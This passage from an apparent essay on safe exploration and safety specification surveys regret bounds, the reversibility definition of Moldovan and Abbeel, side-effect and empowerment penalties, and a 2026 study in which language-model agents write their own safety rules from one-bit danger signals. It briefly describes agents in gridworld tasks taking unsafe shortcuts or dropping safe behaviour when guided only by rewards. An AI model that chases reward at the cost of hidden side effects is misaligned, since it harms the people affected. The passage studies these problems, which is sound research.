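where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up. Standard theory gives a bound of this kind for simple learning problems, and Christiano argues, without a proof, that neural networks should behave similarly.

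With 10,000 decisions and k = 1, and ignoring constants, the bound allows a loss equal to 100 of the worst possible decisions. That loss is tolerable when the worst decision is a badly chosen film, but not when it kills a patient. Delayed feedback increases the allowed loss even when the stakes are low. If the system makes 30 decisions before it can learn from the first, the bound allows a loss equal to 3,000 of the worst decisions. Christiano also acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later, as with a delayed hazard.

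### Avoiding hazards that nobody has listed

The weak form seems harder to deny, but some methods need no list of hazards. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to get back. A novice helicopter pilot stays low enough to land by switching the motor off, and a careful skier does not go down into a valley without a lift. Neither has to name everything that could go wrong. In their definition, an exploration policy is safe if there is a return policy such that

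P(the agent gets home after a recall) ≥ δ,

where the recall can come at an unpredictable moment and δ is a probability that the user picks, such as 0.95.

The return policy has to work despite the agent's uncertainty. Suppose a robot can enter a canyon and considers it equally likely that the only way out is to the left or straight up. A way out exists in either case, but a robot that has to commit to one direction has only a 50 per cent chance of choosing the right one. Entering the canyon is therefore unsafe under the definition at any δ above 0.5.

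Moldovan and Abbeel also show why a list of forbidden states would not be enough. In one of their examples, two policies take the same first action from the same state, but one can get home with a probability of 80 per cent and the other is certain to end in a trap. Neither that action nor the state it leads to is safe or unsafe by itself. Most labels and learned costs in this field apply to single states and actions, so the example is an argument against the usual form of specification as well as against the need for one.

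Checking the definition exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem. The practical algorithm plans in an average of the possible worlds and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose a bridge leads home in one world and collapses in another, with equal odds. In the average world it leads home half the time, but subtracting the penalty of 0.5 leaves zero, so the algorithm doesn't count the bridge as a way home. If the robot knew that the bridge was equally likely to hold or collapse on any crossing, there would be no penalty and the estimate would stay at 0.5. The penalty keeps the safety guarantee valid, but the agent may pass up exploration that was in fact safe. In tests that included a map of Martian terrain, the method explored better than algorithms with no safety rule.

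The method needs prior beliefs about how the world works, with uncertainties linked from place to place, so that the robot can learn about a slope before driving onto it. These are again facts about the world rather than a statement of what is unsafe, so the weak form of the argument appears to be wrong.

Ray and colleagues object that reversibility rules out good irreversible acts along with the bad ones. Removing an inflamed appendix is irreversible, and a robot forbidden to do anything irreversible could not cook an egg. The criterion also permits harm as long as the system can return to its earlier state. A stimulation pattern can cause a patient severe pain that ends as soon as the current stops, and a delivery robot can knock someone over and drive back to its depot.

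Whether the robot has returned home also depends on what counts as being home. If its state is only its position, it can smash a vase and still return to the same state. But nothing is reversible if the state includes every detail of the world, since the battery has drained and the tyres have worn. Somebody has to choose which changes matter, and that choice is a specification, although much shorter than a list of hazards. Amodei and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about penalising change in general, because whether a spinning fan is constant or constantly changing depends on how the designers describe it.

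*AI Safety Gridworlds* treats irreversibility as a specification problem. In one task, the agent must move a box out of its way, and the shorter route pushes the box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The hidden performance function deducts ten points for this, but the observed reward deducts nothing. Leike and colleagues hope for a general rule against such side effects because specifying every safety constraint by hand would be laborious and brittle.

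Another general rule would penalise an agent for gaining influence over its surroundings. One candidate measure of influence is empowerment, the amount of information that an agent's possible actions can transmit to its future state. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit, since the agent can either press it or not. Someone writing down everything the agent does would maximise its empowerment, although the agent has affected only a notebook. A penalty on empowerment needs no list of hazards, but it could be larger for an agent whose actions are written down than for one that can cause a blackout.

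Deferring to a trusted policy is another way to avoid listing what is unsafe. Amodei and colleagues describe an agent that may take any action if a model of the environment predicts that the trusted policy could recover from it. For example, a helicopter may dive as long as that policy could pull out in time. In the work on asking for help, the trusted policy is the human mentor's.

Learning from a trusted person may still rely on an unstated specification of what is unsafe. Somebody has to decide which nurse or driver to trust, and would presumably look at how often people in that person's care came to harm, which requires a view of what harm is. Even so, judging a record afterwards is easier than listing every danger beforehand. The weak form of the argument holds if it means only that somebody applies a standard of harm, but not if it means that someone has to write that standard down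 and give it to the learner.

Learners can now write the specification themselves. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave language-model agents five of the gridworld tasks without telling them what was dangerous. After each step, the agent received one bit showing whether its action had been unsafe. Every three episodes, the language model reviewed the results and rewrote a set of plain-English rules, the only thing it carried forward. By the third round, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically triggered no warnings in any of the tasks. In the box task, the model inferred that the danger depended on which direction the agent approached the box from.

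The warnings came from a program that could read the hidden score, so Gallego considers whether the method is circular. Gallego answers that recognising danger is easier than explaining it, since a reviewer can see that a push went wrong without being able to state the rule about direction. Without warnings, agents that reviewed only their rewards did no better in the box task, and in a boat race they typically abandoned the safe direction they would have taken with no review. When half of all safe steps also produced a false warning, performance fell by 15 per cent on average and by 59 per cent in the worst task. The tests did not include missed dangers or delayed warnings.

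Still, the agent received a warning only after it took a dangerous action, so it had to push the box the wrong way to learn the rule about pushing boxes. In such cases, the agent has to explore before anyone can specify exactly what is unsafe, so someone has to make the exploration safe without that specification.
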